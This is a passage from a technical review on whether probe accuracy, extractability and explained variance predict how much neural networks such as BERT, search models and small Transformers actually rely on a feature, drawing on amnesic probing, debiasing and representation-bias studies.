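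Other studies found that networks ignored features that were easy to decode, or relied less on features that had become easier to extract. This may be because training separates what a network encodes from what it uses, in which case a measure that fails after training might have worked before it. Or the measure may misjudge availability even before training. Most of the contrary evidence comes from networks that had already learned their task, so it cannot show that the measures fail before training.

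### Readable information that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one LSTM trained on the past-tense pairs, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for an LSTM trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Chance was 50%. Results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

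Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In another comparison, replacing them with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy for tense from 82% to 61%. With random vectors, accuracy was still about the same whether or not the training sentences varied in tense.

A final experiment used strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether two strings started with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although less well in smaller networks.

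These results rule out decodability after training as a measure of reliance. They are weaker evidence against it as a measure of availability, because tense and the letter c carried no information about the label. Using them would not have improved the network's predictions, however easy they were to extract. The tense information in the word vectors might still be available for a later task in which tense predicts the label.

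As with SynFlowNet, probes can decode some features even from an untrained network. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested eight frozen language models on geometric constraints. Probes for one kind of constraint scored 0.72 to 0.74 with pretrained weights and 0.68 to 0.69 with random ones, where 1 is perfect.

### Removing a feature from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from a network's activations. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, and removed each property from its last layer as follows:

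1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that this classifier uses.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none does more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered activations to the part of the network that predicts words, and measure the loss of accuracy.

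Removing many directions can do damage regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the table, word prediction was at 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word prediction without property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
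| Grammatical links | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that could be read from this part of the network but wasn't needed there for word prediction. Probes detected them about 25 points better than guessing, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

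In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. Information about phrase boundaries therefore contributed slightly to the task BERT had learned.

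Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy is unrelated to importance, because the rank correlation over the six properties was close to zero (p = 0.87). The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the result on phrase boundaries. Some properties are much easier to guess than others, and if we subtract the accuracy of guessing from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction becomes 0.77. If we instead keep raw accuracy but count only the loss beyond what removing random directions causes, it is 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish any of these values. Properties with many possible answers are also harder to guess and have more directions removed, which could inflate the 0.77 correlation.

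The removal method adds further uncertainty. For grammatical links, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. When the researchers gave the network the correct links as an extra input and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the method had removed other useful information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends more precise methods, including mean projection, which removes one direction for each possible answer and so would remove 41 for grammatical links.

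*Probing via Prompting* reached a similar conclusion for GPT-2 with a different method. The researchers identified the attention heads (the units that combine information from different words) that mattered most for each property, and removed the same number for every property. Ranking the properties by the resulting loss in word prediction gave a different order from ranking them by probe accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that removing heads may also remove unrelated information.

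### Debiased models with more extractable biases

Extractability measured after training can even be higher when a network uses a feature less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied versions of BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This fails for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share the same words although the second doesn't follow from the first. A stricter version of the shortcut also requires the words to appear in the same order in both sentences.

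All the debiasing methods they tested use a weak model that captures the shortcut and makes the main model depend on it less. One method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the loss for each example by

(1 − p_b)^γ

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

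Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability with a linear probe, as the factor by which the online code compresses the labels. They also tested each model on sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows extractability, then accuracy on those pairs, for models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs.

| Model | All words appear | Words appear in the same order |
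|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 / 38.9% | 3.2 / 6.5% |
| Product of experts (another debiasing method) | 3.6 / 63.5% | 3.9 / 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 / 74.0% | 4.7 / 57.6% |

All eight debiased models were more accurate than the ordinary model on pairs that contradict the shortcut, and the shortcut was more extractable from all eight than from the ordinary model. When the researchers varied only γ, from 1 to 4, extractability rose with the strength of the debiasing. This is the best evidence that debiasing caused the increase, because the method stayed the same. Debiasing had little effect on the extractability of nine other linguistic properties.

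The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. The researchers calculated seven correlations between extractability and improvement on difficult examples, across three datasets and three shortcuts, including the presence of negative words such as "not". Six were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each was based on six to eight models, and none was significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, two methods improved accuracy on the difficult pairs while making the word-overlap shortcut slightly less extractable.

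A network may need to detect a shortcut to override it, which would explain why the two can rise together. High extractability could then mean either that the network follows the shortcut or that it has learned when not to. Measuring extractability in the pretrained model would not resolve this, because all the debiased models started from the same BERT, where the value was 1.9. The differences in reliance came from the training objective, so a forecast would have to account for it.

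The overlap between two probes may be more informative than the strength of either one. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) fits one linear probe for the task and one for the shortcut, then measures how much their directions overlap. In one experiment, capital letters indicated the sentiment of film reviews. When this shortcut was right 99% of the time in training, a Llama model's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%. Penalizing the overlap between the two directions during training made models much more robust to this shortcut and to one based on shared words. It helped little with a shortcut based on a speaker's name before the text, for which the two directions were already almost perpendicular.

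### Gender information in search models

How extractability relates to use also depends on what a task requires. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues) examined 25 search models, each trained from a different copy of BERT. A search model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and retrieves the documents most similar to the query. Training for search made a person's gender 9% to 47% more extractable from documents, depending on the copy, and occupation 19% to 38% more.

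These values did not correlate with performance on the two most widely used search benchmarks. But models from which gender was more extractable performed better on queries that involve a person's gender. The researchers then removed gender from the models' representations, using the same method as Elazar and colleagues. Performance fell by about 5 points on these queries and did not change on queries about entities without a gender. The models therefore used gender information for queries that involved it, which a test on general queries would not have shown.

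Performance also differed between queries about men and queries about women, and the gap stayed the same after the researchers removed gender information. They suggest that the cause is in the documents or the queries; for example, articles about women may be less informative. A difference in performance between groups is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on gender. In earlier work on language models, however, reducing gender information did reduce bias in classifying biographies and resolving pronouns.

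### Failures before training

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) tested a measure taken before the task. Li made two collections of artificial sequences. Each sequence was a long background pattern followed by six symbols that could determine a label. In collection A, the background was very regular, but the ending was informative in only 10% of sequences. In collection B, the background was less regular, and the ending was informative in 95%.

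Li trained a small Transformer on each collection to predict the next symbol, and scored the collection by how low the model's loss became. This score reflects how much regularity the model learned from the data. Li then trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the labels from the frozen activations, and tested it on sequences with altered backgrounds. A scored better in all three runs. The probe was more accurate with B in two runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and with A in the third, by less than one point.

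Two further experiments tested each difference separately. When only the backgrounds differed, the score favoured A by as much as before, but average accuracy differed by less than a point. The score therefore mainly reflected the background, which was irrelevant to the label. When only the endings differed, accuracy favoured B by 1.6 points on average, so the informative endings do not by themselves explain the large gaps.

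Li's score was measured before the task, so late measurement cannot explain the failure. But the score covers everything a model learns from a collection, and the experiment compares collections, not features that compete for a label. The experiment gives good reason not to use an overall measure of structure to predict performance on a particular task, but it does not test measures of how easily a network can extract one chosen feature.

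Experiments with competing features provide better evidence that a measure taken before training can wrongly predict which feature a network will use. Networks trained with the Muon optimizer followed a single bright pixel more often than handwriting that covered many pixels, although pixel footprint predicts the opposite. Counting linear pieces predicts that a network will rely on a feature that needs only one straight boundary, but other networks did not rely solely on such a feature. These measures leave out the optimizer or the architecture, which affected the outcome.

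Linear decodability and description length can both account for the network. No published experiment with competing features appears to show a clear reversal for either measure when it was taken before training, but few experiments have tested for one. The eight-point example shows that a reversal is possible if the probe is applied to the raw input, because a wide nonlinear network can learn an XOR faster than a faint feature that the probe decodes perfectly.

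*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) shows why it helps to measure a network before fine-tuning and why measuring it afterwards can mislead. The researchers pretrained a Transformer to count symbols in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a particular symbol in data that also contained a spurious cue. If the model had rarely been asked to count that symbol in pretraining, it did well after fine-tuning only when the cue was present. In most cases, probes could still recover the count of a symbol from the original task after fine-tuning, although the new task did not require it.

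### Features that a network has learned equally well

A network can use two features equally well but represent one far more strongly. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured this in their network, which had one output for a single input bit and another for the parity of four bits. The single bit explained more than 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, and the parity only about 5%.

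The earlier experiments by Lampinen and colleagues show that difficulty is only one cause of such gaps. Learning order accounts for part of this gap. Much of the rest arose because a network can compute a parity in several ways, each producing different activation patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the parity first and counted the variance explained by every combination of the four bits.

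Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half, although the network learned all of them perfectly. Transformers that gave the values of several features in sequence represented the earlier ones more strongly near the output. Features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, explained more variance than features with two, such as whether the noun is plural.

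Some results were exceptions to the usual preference for easy features. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In plain networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the harder feature had a slight advantage by the end.

The variance a feature explains is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a network uses it. Decodability can also understate what a network uses, because a network could in principle use information that no simple probe can read. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. This technique is too slow for many practical uses, so ordinary networks are unlikely to do anything so extreme.

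How strongly a feature is represented can still affect how much a later classifier relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues froze networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, then trained new classifiers on their activations. The two features predicted the new label independently and equally well. The classifiers relied on both about equally when both were weak predictors, but increasingly on the easier one as both became more predictive. Decoding accuracy could not have predicted this preference, because a linear layer had already learned to read both features from these activations and accuracy would have been almost the same for each.

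This experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test, because the network's training was complete before the new task began. It does not show that variance caused the preference, since the feature with more variance was also easier. Researchers could separate variance from difficulty by using equally difficult features and making one rarer in the first round of training. If new classifiers then preferred the more common feature when both were equally predictive and equally frequent, the strength of the representation would be the likely cause.
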